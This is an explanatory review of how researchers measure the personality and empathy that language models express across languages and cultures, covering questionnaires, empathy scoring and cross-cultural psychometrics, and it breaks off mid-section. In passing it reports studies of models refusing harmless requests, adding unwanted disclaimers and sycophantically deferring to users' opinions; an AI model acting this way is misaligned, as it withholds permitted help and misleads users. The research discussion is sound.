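# Cultural variation in the personality and empathy that large language models express, and how to benchmark it

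## What do personality, empathy and culture mean when a language model is being tested?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on them, and people write to these assistants in dozens of languages, often about private troubles. Readers tend to form an impression of an assistant's character from its replies, and may find it friendly, stiff or a bit too eager to please. Psychologists and computer scientists have borrowed tests from personality psychology and psychotherapy research to measure that impression, and some study whether it changes with the user's language or country. In this research, expressed personality means the traits that people would read from a model's output, whether or not the model has an inner character.

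In an invented example, a man writes to an assistant in English that his father died last month, he cannot concentrate at work and he feels he is letting everybody down. The reply reads: "I feel so sad for you. It must be exhausting to sit at a desk as if nothing had happened. What happened today?" He then sends the same message in Polish, and the reply, translated into English, reads: "Please accept my condolences. Bereavement often affects concentration. Ask your manager for a few days of leave and keep regular hours of sleep."

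The English reply is warmer and the Polish one more direct, but one pair of replies is very little evidence. Models usually choose words partly at random, so a second English reply might have been no warmer than the Polish one. The translation may have changed the tone of the plea. A Polish reader might also find the practical advice kinder. To turn the anecdote into a finding, researchers need an agreed way to describe personality and score empathy, and they need to decide what "culture" means in the experiment.

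### The Big Five and the rating scale

Most of these studies describe personality by the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a dimension on which everybody falls somewhere, so nobody simply "is" an extravert. Psychologists usually measure the traits with a self-report test, in which respondents rate short statements about themselves. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain stock of such statements. Its 50-item questionnaire has a five-point rating scale, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), and includes these:

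| Trait | Agreement indicates more of it | Agreement indicates less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | Get chores done right away | Leave my belongings around |
| Extraversion | Start conversations | Don't talk a lot |
| Agreeableness | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
| Neuroticism | Get stressed out easily | Am relaxed most of the time |

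The statements in the right-hand column are reverse-keyed, so the scorer subtracts each of those answers from 6 before averaging. This offers some protection against response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything. The IPIP scores its fourth trait as emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so a researcher who confuses the two could report an anxious respondent as calm.

A researcher gives a model such a test by putting the statement and the scale into a prompt and reading the number the model returns. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, instead ranked the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

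A trait score combines several qualities into one number. *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students* used a short questionnaire that covers agreeableness with one statement each for compassion, respectfulness and trust. The Polish reply above is respectful but not very compassionate, and a single agreeableness score would blur that difference, which the grieving man would notice.

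### Self-description, behaviour and impression

A model's self-reported personality is easy to confuse with its behaviour and with the impression it makes on readers. For agreeableness, a self-report score records how the model rates itself on a questionnaire, such as a 5 for sympathizing with others. A behavioural test can record whether the model gives way to a user under pressure. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having the model answer moral dilemmas, then showing it the same dilemmas with a user's contrary opinion and recording whether it switched its answers. To measure impressions, people have to read the model's replies and rate them.

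A model's self-reported personality does not reliably predict its behaviour. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but the tendency to give way to the user hardly changed (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Only about 24% of the links they tested between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

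Models' self-reports may match their behavior poorly even when the questions are about things models do, rather than chores and belongings. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about behaviors such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He compared the models' self-ratings with the ratings that 151 people gave to samples of their replies. The average correlation was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human raters agreed far better with model judges (language models that score the output of other models), at 0.51, which suggests that the replies did contain differences raters could detect. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can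 LLM "Self-report"?*, had already found only weak correlations between self-reports and users' impressions across 500 chatbots designed with distinct personalities.

Holding this against models may be unfair. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They asked models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific behaviour, then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. The correlation averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about what psychologists find in people, while the Big Five still predicted almost nothing. But when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy, the tendency to defer to the user's opinion. Separate conversations are the realistic case, because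 users do not normally start a chat with a questionnaire. So if a model's Big Five scores differ between English and Polish, it describes itself differently in the two languages, but we would have to compare its replies to find out whether the grieving man gets a different one.

Impressions also have a weakness, because they depend on the setting. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, generated dialogues with GPT-5.2 and had another model rate the personality they conveyed. With no trait specified, GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious and less open when it played a shop assistant than when it just chatted. Nagao and colleagues call their scores estimates of perceived personality, and they did not check them against human raters.

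### Scoring empathy in a reply

Psychologists divide empathy into a cognitive part, understanding what another person thinks and feels, and an affective part, feeling something in response. Some add a motivational part, the wish to help. Human empathy tests mostly ask people to rate statements about themselves, such as whether they have trouble seeing a matter as somebody else sees it. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, argue that this makes little sense for a machine, which nobody can meaningfully interview about its "trait empathy", and that researchers should look at observable behaviour instead. For a language model, that behaviour is expressed empathy, meaning signs in the text that the writer has understood another person's feelings and cares about them. A reply can contain these signs whether or not the system understood or felt anything.

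The best-known scheme for finding them is EPITOME. Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed it with clinical psychologists for online peer support and described it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). It covers emotional reactions (the writer expresses warmth or concern), interpretations (the writer conveys an understanding of the other person's feelings or experience) and explorations (the writer asks about feelings or experiences the person has not mentioned). Each is scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

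The invented English reply scores well:

- "I feel so sad for you" names the emotion, which makes it a strong emotional reaction: 2. "Everything will be fine" would have earned 1.
- "It must be exhausting to sit at a desk as if nothing had happened" names the feeling it infers, so the interpretation is strong as well: 2. A bare "I understand how you feel" is weak.
- "What happened today?" is a generic question: 1. "Are you feeling alone right now?" would be a strong exploration, because it names the feeling it asks about.

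The Polish reply perhaps scores 1 for its condolences and nothing for the rest. Under EPITOME, a reply that only advises or informs counts as showing no empathy. This rule follows the older therapy scales, and it matters when the scheme is used in other cultures because it lowers the score for care expressed mainly through advice. People don't typically score high either. Annotators found a strong emotional reaction in 461 of 7,062 replies from the support platform TalkLife.

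The explorations part of the scheme also assumes a conversation of several turns, because it concerns follow-up questions. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) uses single health queries, so it drops explorations and keeps emotional reactions and interpretations. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses, which annotators score, may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives. Measuring perceived empathy requires asking recipients. *Watching AI Think* (2026), for example, had users rate statements such as "The chatbot sympathized with me" from 0 to 100.

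### Three ways of bringing in culture

Culture enters these experiments through the prompt language, through a cultural persona prompt or through indirect cues in the user's message.

Changing only the language of a prompt shows what replies people who write in that language receive. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English posts from mental-health forums into 30 languages. They translated the models' replies back into English, ran automatic EPITOME classifiers on them, and counted how often a reply had the same profile as the reply to the English original. The profiles matched 82% of the time for GPT-4o and 45% of the time for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

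The classifiers behind those percentages recorded only whether each mechanism was present, so they would count "I feel so sad for you" and "Please accept my condolences" as the same. They were right about 87%, 87% and 96% of the time on the three mechanisms. If their errors were independent, they would get a whole profile right only about 73% of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely classifier errors. Gupta and colleagues also did not check whether translation preserves empathy, which would have required clinical annotators in many languages. The differences that remain may not be cultural. Llama's matches fell from 55% in Romance languages to 29% in Dravidian ones such as Tamil, and the overlap in factual content between its answers and the English ones fell from 0.48 to 0.10. This looks more like poor ability in Dravidian languages than adaptation to their speakers.

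A cultural persona prompt tells the model to answer as someone from a named country, such as Poland. The test can stay in English throughout, which removes the translation problem, but it then measures how the model portrays a Polish person. This is relevant to researchers who want simulated survey respondents and to writers of dialogue. It provides little evidence of how the model treats a Polish user who hasn't asked it to adopt a persona.

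Indirect cues come closest to that. Suppose the grieving man writes in English and mentions that he is flying home to Kraków to visit the grave on All Saints' Day. The experiment tests whether the model takes his background into account without being told to. But such cues convey more than culture. A planned visit to a grave is itself a reason for a sympathetic reply, so the comparison message needs an equally sad detail from another culture.

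### Default behaviour and imitation

The persona experiments measure how well a model can play an assigned persona, while the others mostly measure how it responds when it hasn't been given one. A model could imitate forty nationalities very well and still answer every real user in the same way.

There is evidence that a model's questionnaire answers can differ from how it replies to real queries. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real queries, each with five candidate replies that earlier research had linked to traits and values through the ratings of 681 people. They calculated the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply. Demographic persona prompts shifted the models' questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real differences between groups of people, but produced no such shifts in the probabilities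 of the replies. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found that the personality they prompted did show up in social media posts the models wrote. The results may differ because writing a post in character is closer to acting than answering somebody's question is.

How well a model imitates people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, distinguishes between reproducing the answers of a particular human sample and reproducing the population whose writing the model was trained on. These populations can differ, so a model could accurately imitate Poles who write online but misrepresent Poles as a whole.

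### Reliability and construct validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. One way to check this is to repeat the test with changes that should not affect the results. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models the same questions in 250 different orders and found that reordering alone could shift the personality scores considerably. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A researcher who uses one order in English and another in Polish could easily mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the language.

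Another check is whether responses to items on the same trait are correlated. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items equals *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − the sum of the item variances ÷ the variance of the total score). It approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. A test can be reliable without it, like a bathroom scale that is wrong by the same ten kilos every morning. Serapio-García and colleagues checked for validity in several ways. Extraversion scores from two questionnaires should agree (convergent validity) and should be clearly less related to scores for other traits (discriminant validity). They should also relate to outside measures in the way psychologists expect (criterion validity). Larger, instruction-trained models did better on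 these checks. But the outside measures were eleven more psychological tests, so this part of the evidence only compares a model's answers on some tests with its answers on others. Contreras's instrument was highly reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93 on every scale, but still failed when he compared it with what people saw in the replies. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term ecological validity for how well test scores match behaviour in realistic tasks, and treats it as the crucial kind of validity for models.

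Even if a test passes in both English and Polish, its scores in the two languages may not be on the same scale. A shared scale also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group.

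## How do psychologists compare personality and empathy between cultures?

To check whether a model plays a Pole convincingly, researchers need to know how Poles answer the questionnaire. Psychologists have been collecting such answers from dozens of countries since the 1980s, and the national averages differ. They still disagree about how much of the difference comes from the people rather than the questionnaire.

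### Traits in 56 nations

*The geographic distribution of Big Five personality traits* (Schmitt, Allik and colleagues, 2007) compared 17,837 people from 56 nations. Respondents filled in the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 short statements, in one of about 30 languages. The results use a scale on which the American average is 50 and ten points equal one American standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an individual from the average).

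On conscientiousness, the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored highest (55.7) and Japan lowest (37.8), a gap of 1.8 standard deviations. Taken literally, this means the average Japanese respondent is less conscientious than about 97% of Congolese respondents. That is hard to believe, although disbelief based on national stereotypes is also weak evidence. Most gaps between countries are much smaller. On agreeableness, for example, Poland scored 46.7 and the United Kingdom 47.3, a difference too small to notice in conversation.

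Some checks support the averages. Statements that go together in the United States also tend to go together elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.98 for the world as a whole and 0.88 for Africa and for South and Southeast Asia. Men's and women's averages are also correlated across nations, at 0.80 for conscientiousness, but the same correlation would appear if men and women in each nation shared a habit of answering in a certain way.

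Comparing results from different questionnaires is a more demanding check, and the agreement is poor. For 27 cultures, Schmitt and colleagues also had averages from a longer test, the NEO-PI-R. The two sets of averages correlated at about 0.45 for extraversion, neuroticism and conscientiousness, 0.27 for openness and 0.22 for agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth. When the same individuals take both tests, the correlations typically exceed 0.60. A nation's openness on the short test correlated more strongly with its extraversion on the long one (0.73) than with its openness. Some of the disagreement comes from the samples. The French sample was 136 college students who described themselves as unusually introverted, and leaving France out raised the correlation for extraversion from 0.44 to 0.52.

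Psychologists can also ask people to rate someone else's personality. In *Personality Profiles of Cultures*, McCrae and Terracciano (2005) had college students from 51 cultures each rate a person they knew well, for a total of 12,156 people. National averages for extraversion from these ratings correlated at 0.68 with averages from self-reports. Rating someone else is better than self-reporting and removes the temptation to flatter oneself, but the raters still share a language and a set of standards with the people they rate.

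Even if the averages are right, you can infer little from them about any one person. In *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) analysed IPIP-NEO answers from 130,602 people in 22 countries. The answers came from data that John Johnson collected online, which researchers have since used as a target for models. Country accounted for an average of 1.8% of the variation between individuals across 30 narrow traits, with a high of 5.3% for liberalism. By comparison, sex accounted for more than 8% of the variation in emotionality.

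A share of 1.8% means that a typical respondent's national average is only about 0.13 standard deviations from the overall mean. This probably understates the differences between countries, because about 69% of the respondents came from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are similar to one another, and everyone took the test in English. In the same data, Romania and Finland are 0.89 standard deviations apart on conscientiousness. Kajonius and Mac Giolla also estimate that differences within countries were up to three times as large as those between countries in the two older surveys, which implies a larger role for country than they found in their own data.

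Countries' personality rankings differ from one survey to another. Earlier research put the Scandinavian countries at the top for extraversion, while Kajonius and Mac Giolla found them in the lower half. For the 16 countries also studied by McCrae and Terracciano, the two studies' country averages correlated at between 0.32 (agreeableness) and 0.54 (openness). Researchers who mark a model's portrayal of a Swede as too introverted should therefore say which survey they are comparing it with.

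### Empathy in 63 countries

Most cross-national data on empathy come from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980. It has four scales of seven statements each. The empathic concern scale measures sympathy for unfortunate people ("I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me"). The perspective taking scale measures the tendency to see things from another person's point of view. The other two measure personal distress at another's suffering and absorption in fictional characters.

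Researchers often use only the first two scales and call the result empathy. These scales measure fairly separate things. They correlated at 0.23 among 220 respondents in *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*. A country could therefore get a middling total because its people are tender but seldom consider other people's points of view, or because of the opposite pattern.

Chopik, O'Brien and Konrath surveyed 104,365 adults for the largest comparison, *Differences in Empathic Concern and Perspective Taking Across 63 Countries*. On a scale from 1 to 5, average national empathy scores ranged from 3.97 in Ecuador to 3.15 in Lithuania, according to LSM's *Baltics have the least empathetic people in the world*. The United States came seventh with 3.72, the United Kingdom 47th with 3.47 and Poland 60th with 3.32.

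The headline is much too strong for the data. Live Science's *The Most and Least Empathetic Countries in the World* reported that about 75% of the respondents lived in the United States, while Ecuador contributed 39 people and Lithuania 32. If individual Lithuanians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, an ordinary assumption for a scale like this, 32 people are enough to estimate the national average only to within about 0.23 points either way. Lithuania could then rank anywhere from last place to the mid-fifties. Those 32 were also Lithuanians who had found an English-language survey online and could answer it. Live Science adds that people tend to answer English surveys somewhat as English speakers do, so the survey may have hidden some real variation.

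The range is also narrow. In *Empathy and its associations with age and sociodemographic characteristics*, a large British survey, women averaged 4.06 on empathic concern and men 3.70. That gap of 0.36 within one country is larger than the 0.25 between the American and British averages in the world ranking. Chopik told LSM that the countries had similar scores and that small differences could move a country several places.

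Countries with higher empathy scores also scored higher on collectivism, agreeableness, conscientiousness, self-esteem and helpful behaviour. The link with helpful behaviour gives some support to the empathy scores. The other correlations may partly reflect a readiness to describe oneself favourably, since a person who ticks 5 for kindness may well tick 5 for reliability too.

### How equal people get unequal scores

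Measurement invariance gives this suspicion a precise form. Psychologists describe a person's answer to one statement as

*x* = intercept + loading × trait + error

where *x* is the number the person ticks. The intercept is the answer expected from somebody with an average amount of the trait, if we set that average at zero. The loading is how far the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error is everything else, from a second statement hidden in the wording to a slip of the pen. Researchers fit this equation to all groups at once and require more and more of it to be the same in each.

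| Level of invariance | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which trait | The general structure of the traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly traits correlate |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of a trait |
| Residual, or strict | The size of the errors as well | How precisely the test measures each group |

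*Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* explains that metric invariance is enough for comparing correlations, but not for comparing averages. Metric invariance fails if a question's loading is 0.6 in one country and 0.3 in another. People one unit above their country's average on the trait would then answer 0.6 points higher than the average person in the first country, but only 0.3 points higher in the second.

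A shifted intercept does its damage more quietly. Take two countries whose people are equally agreeable: the average is 0 in both, and the standard deviation is 1. The statement is "Sympathize with others' feelings", and its loading is 0.6 in both. But the translation in the second country sounds a little sentimental, so people there tick lower numbers, and the intercept is 3.4 instead of 3.8. The average answers are then:

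- first country: 3.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.8
- second country: 3.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.4

The two groups are equally agreeable, but a researcher who assumes equal intercepts would divide the gap of 0.4 by the loading of 0.6 and report that the second group is two-thirds of a standard deviation less agreeable. This false gap is the same size as the one between the United States and Poland in the empathy ranking.

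If only two of ten statements behave like this, the false difference in the average answer shrinks to 0.08, and the researcher can identify those two because the other eight show no gap.

Such shifts can occur even when the translation is good. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "talkative", which takes on a negative meaning in German, Portuguese and Samoan. It also mentions *renqing*, a set of Chinese social norms that make generosity a duty. When everyone is obliged to be helpful, people who describe themselves as helpful reveal less about their character.

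Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications and found no personality instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, so they warn against drawing conclusions from differences in national averages. Statements can work differently even in culturally similar countries. Kajonius and Mac Giolla cite a comparison of Americans and the Dutch in which this was true of up to a fifth of the statements for a trait.

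### Habits of answering and the neighbours

Some shifts affect many statements together. For example, people in one country may agree more readily with any statement. Suppose someone whose true openness is 3 on the five-point scale adds half a point to every answer. The error would cancel out if half the statements were reverse-keyed, but the Big Five Inventory measures openness with eight ordinary statements and two reverse-keyed ones. The ordinary statements average 3.5 and the reverse-keyed ones average 2.5 after reversal, so the person's openness score is 3.3 instead of 3.

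A reluctance to tick "agree" seems to have affected openness scores in the 56-nation survey. Schmitt and colleagues calculated an index of how readily each nation's respondents agreed with statements, and the four nations with the lowest values, Ukraine, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, also had the four lowest openness scores. Real openness might be low in all four, but a reluctance to agree would explain the same pattern. Correcting for agreement raised the correlation with the other questionnaire's national averages from 0.27 to 0.40 for openness, but only from 0.22 to 0.27 for agreeableness, so most of the discrepancy in agreeableness must have some other source.

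Other people favour the ends of the scale whatever the topic. Reverse-keying does not correct this, because a 1 on a reversed statement becomes a 5, which is just as extreme. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* points out that every comparison of groups assumes that their members use the response scale in the same way.

The reference-group effect is harder to correct for. People usually decide whether "Get chores done right away" describes them by comparing themselves with those around them. A woman who does the washing-up the same evening four days out of five may give herself a 2 in a town where everybody does it at once, but a 4 in a more relaxed town. If people in two countries judge themselves by their compatriots, a real difference between the countries can shrink, disappear or reverse in the scores. Japan's low score for conscientiousness may be an example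 of this, but the questionnaire answers alone cannot show whether it is.

A test of invariance also may not detect the effect of a stricter local standard. If the standard lowers the answers to all ten statements by the same 0.4 points, and the ten loadings are equal, no statement stands out. The equation fits just as well with a lower trait average as with ten lower intercepts, and the software reports a difference in the trait.

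### Does invariance have to hold?

This gap is one of two arguments against requiring invariance before comparing cultures. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, argues that invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for valid measurement. It is insufficient because invariance tests miss an outside influence that shifts answers to every statement in the same way, as the arithmetic above shows.

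The claim that it is unnecessary is more contentious. The commentary argues that six statements about self-concept need not work identically for men and women, and treats the differences as part of what the questionnaire measures. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn how people describe themselves on those six statements. It is harder to defend if the goal is to compare an underlying trait, because the result then depends on which statements the questionnaire includes. In the ten-statement example, dropping the two awkwardly translated statements reduces the difference from 0.08 to zero.

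Researchers disagree less about invariance than the vocabulary suggests. "Strict" invariance technically means invariance at the residual level, which many researchers who insist on testing do not require. For instance, *Mental Health and Subjective Vitality in Arabic-Speaking North Africa* found that its questionnaire fell short of strict invariance but held that this did not rule out comparing national averages. The main disagreement is over the scalar level. A common compromise is partial invariance, in which researchers let a few statements differ and compare the groups on the rest. This works if most of the statements are sound and nothing has shifted them all together.

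Kajonius and Mac Giolla say the field's working assumption is *sufficient* equivalence, and they suggest that better measurement might shrink the already small differences between countries. It might also enlarge them, if respondents have been comparing themselves with their neighbours. Passing the scalar test is a sensible minimum for using national averages as an answer key, and agreement with something other than a questionnaire would be better. The metric level is enough for testing whether agreeable people are also less anxious in each country.

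### One test for everybody, or a local one

All these surveys take the etic approach, which applies the same test in every culture. This allows comparison, but the test can only detect traits its designers thought of. The emic approach builds a test from the concepts and words that people in one culture use to describe each other. Such a test fits that culture better, but its scores may have no counterpart in other cultures.

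The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory (CPAI) combines the two. According to Sheppard and colleagues, three of its four factors roughly correspond to the Big Five: social potency (extraversion and openness), dependability (conscientiousness and emotional stability) and accommodation (agreeableness). The fourth, interpersonal relatedness, covers saving face for oneself and others, avoiding open conflict, maintaining at least superficial harmony and returning favours. It doesn't clearly match any Big Five trait. Two people could therefore score the same for agreeableness on a Big Five questionnaire even if only one of them would take care not to embarrass a colleague in a meeting.

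Psychologists in South Africa built an inventory from the way speakers of the country's 11 official languages describe personality. Black South Africans used fewer general traits, such as "outgoing", than White South Africans did, and more descriptions of behavior in specific situations, such as taking care of friends when they are unwell. The resulting test has one factor for positive conduct in relationships and another for negative conduct, but no agreeableness scale. It proved equivalent across four of the country's ethnic groups.

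*Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls the Big Five personality structure a "near universal", which seems about right for people who have been to school and can complete a questionnaire. Among indigenous forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon, many of them illiterate, researchers could not reproduce the five traits. According to Kajonius and Mac Giolla, they found only two, prosociality and industriousness. Perhaps personality is organised differently there, or perhaps the questionnaire works poorly in that setting, and we cannot tell which from one study of one people. The second explanation has some support from the 56-nation survey, where answers to the extraversion statements were much less consistent with one another in Africa (a reliability of 0.55) than in North America (0.84). Other researchers compared the personality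 words of many languages and found that only three traits recurred reliably.

### Feeling, understanding and comforting

Self-reports of empathy are a poor guide to how well people understand each other. In the first study in *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain* (Atkins, Uskul and Cooper, 2016), 38 British and 33 East Asian students at a British university watched short videos of a needle piercing a hand. Both groups thought the person was in the same amount of pain, but the British students reported feeling worse while they watched (by 0.83 standard deviations).

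A second experiment used videos of British people talking about painful social experiences. British participants again reported more concern, but East Asian participants judged the speakers' feelings more accurately, even though the speakers were not from their own group. The British would therefore have ranked as more empathetic on a questionnaire like the IRI but less empathetic on a test of accuracy.

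Atkins and colleagues had predicted the difference in reported feeling because people in East Asian cultures more often hold back emotion to preserve harmony. Other evidence is limited and mixed. An earlier study of young Canadians found more personal distress among those of East Asian background, the opposite of the needle result. In another study, East Asians read the feelings of people close to them more accurately than European Americans did, but strangers' feelings less accurately.

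Cultures also differ in the kinds of support people find comforting. Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008), in *Culture and Social Support*, distinguish explicit support, in which people tell others about a problem and ask for advice or consolation, from implicit support, in which they take comfort in others' company without discussing it. They conclude that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask for support, because they worry about how asking will affect the relationship, and that they benefit more from implicit support. Repeatedly asking a bereaved person how he feels may therefore comfort or burden him, depending on his culture.

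Western cultures also differ from one another. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014), in *Focusing on the Negative*, compared American and German sympathy cards and found that the American cards had more positive and less negative content. They then asked people to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died. Americans felt less comfortable than Germans about dwelling on the loss in their condolences, partly because they were keener to avoid negative feelings themselves. The research does not cover Poles, and we can't assume that they console each other as Germans do just because the two countries are neighbours.

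## Do a model's personality scores change with language and assigned nationality?

Changing the language of a questionnaire can change a model's personality scores, and so can telling the model to be Korean or American. Researchers disagree about how large and how stable these changes are. It is unclear whether they bring the model's scores closer to those of people who speak the language or live in the country.

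### GPT-4 as an American and as a Korean

Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) ran an early experiment on this in August 2023, reported in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*. It is now mostly of historical interest because much newer models have replaced the two it tested, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They told each model to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two statements per trait, in English or Korean. Each model completed the questionnaire 1,000 times for each combination of nationality and language, for a total of 8,000.

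The researchers compared the models' results with two published surveys, one American and one Korean. The Koreans had scored lower than the Americans on all five traits, where the fifth trait is emotional stability rather than neuroticism. GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when it answered in English as an American and in Korean as a Korean. GPT-3.5 reproduced only some of them.

Because the Koreans scored lower on all five traits, anything that made GPT-4 describe its Korean character slightly less favourably would have produced all five matches. The matches are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

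The table below shows the differences, calculated from the averages that Niszczota and colleagues report. Each figure is the American score minus the Korean score, where scores can range from 2 to 14. In the last two columns, only one factor differs, either the nationality (with the questionnaire in English) or the language (with an American character).

| Trait | Real people | GPT-4, both changed | GPT-4, only nationality changed | GPT-4, only language changed |
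|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 | −0.62 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For conscientiousness, nearly all of the difference comes from the language. Giving an American character the questionnaire in Korean instead of English lowered the score by 0.86 points, while making the character Korean and keeping the questionnaire in English lowered it by only 0.14. For extraversion, the combined effect resembles the human figure only because the effects of language and nationality partly cancelled out.

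The human scores may have the same problem, because the Americans answered in English and the Koreans in Korean. A translation that led people to give lower ratings would widen the gap between the two groups. Niszczota and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that translation is an unlikely cause, but that research does not rule out that Koreans and Americans use rating scales differently. If they do, GPT-4 may have reproduced a difference in how people answer questionnaires rather than a difference in personality.

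GPT-4's characters also varied far less than real people do. Conscientiousness had a standard deviation of 2.64 among the real Americans and 0.75 among the simulated ones, even though the researchers had set randomness to its maximum. The article reports the gaps between Americans and Koreans in standard deviations, which inflates GPT-4's gaps because its characters vary so little. Its gap in conscientiousness is 1.10 standard deviations, about twice the human gap of 0.56, although it is smaller in points. For openness, where the real Americans and Koreans differed most, GPT-4's gap in points was less than a third of the human one.

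GPT-4's scores were also higher than the real averages, by a mean of 1.11 points for the Americans and 1.70 for the Koreans. Niszczota and colleagues suspect that the cause is training in which human raters reward a model for pleasant answers, which may also make its characters describe themselves too favourably.

The two statements about emotional stability were barely correlated in GPT-4's answers. Cronbach's alpha was 0.73 in the original American sample, but 0.19 in GPT-4's English answers and 0.16 in its Korean ones. A low alpha is normal for a two-statement scale of a broad trait, but a fall from 0.73 to below 0.2 means that the score is a poor summary of the two answers. Two statements per trait are also too few for the usual tests of measurement invariance.

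### The same questionnaires in eight languages

Other researchers have changed only the language, without assigning a nationality. For *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 21 psychological questionnaires with 777 questions, covering 112 subscales. They machine-translated the questionnaires from English into seven languages and had two researchers check a sample. They then gave them to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

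Models often refuse personality questions about things an AI doesn't do, such as going to parties, or give a neutral answer. They gave usable answers 70% of the time when given only the questionnaire, and 90% when Xie and colleagues told them to respond as a person taking a psychological test. The scores therefore describe a model playing a test-taker of no specified nationality.

On 43 of the 112 subscales, the scores in other languages differed from the English ones by between 5% and 20.2% of the maximum score. These are the examples that Xie and colleagues highlight, averaged over the models:

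| Language | Subscale | Shift from English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Self-worth based on God's love | +20.2% |
| Arabic | Interest in religious activities | +6.7% |
| Japanese | Emotional side of perfectionism | +9.1% |
| Chinese | Emotional side of perfectionism | +9.0% |
| Russian | Extraversion | +8.2% |
| Japanese | Fear of failure | +7.5% |
| Japanese | Optimism | −6.4% |
| German | Optimism | −5.8% |
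| French | Preference for ranking one's goals (hierarchical thinking style) | −6.0% |
| French | Preference for following set rules (executive thinking style) | −5.6% |

Only the Russian result directly concerns a Big Five trait. On a five-point scale, a shift of 8.2% would be about 0.4 points, which is larger than the gap of about 0.25 points between Americans and the British in the world ranking of empathy.

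The smaller shifts in the table are less convincing. Telling the models to act as a test-taker raised some scores by an average of 3.3% and lowered others by an average of 2.1%, so a 5% shift is not far above the effect of rewording the prompt. The examples were also chosen from 784 comparisons (112 subscales in seven languages), and a few awkward machine translations would be enough to produce some large shifts. The Arabic result on God's love still stands out clearly, and it makes sense if religion is more prominent in the Arabic text the models learned from.

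Xie and colleagues did not compare the shifts with data from people, so we do not know whether a model's answers in Russian resemble those of Russians. They assume that bilingual people get the same results in both of their languages, which would make the shifts unique to models. But bilingual people may also answer an English survey somewhat as English speakers do. Xie and colleagues see no need to eliminate the shifts, and call for better ways to measure and interpret them.

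### The dispute over Chinese and English prompts

The most publicised claim about prompt language comes from *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they collected 100 responses per language on each measure and found that both models' answers differed consistently between the two languages.

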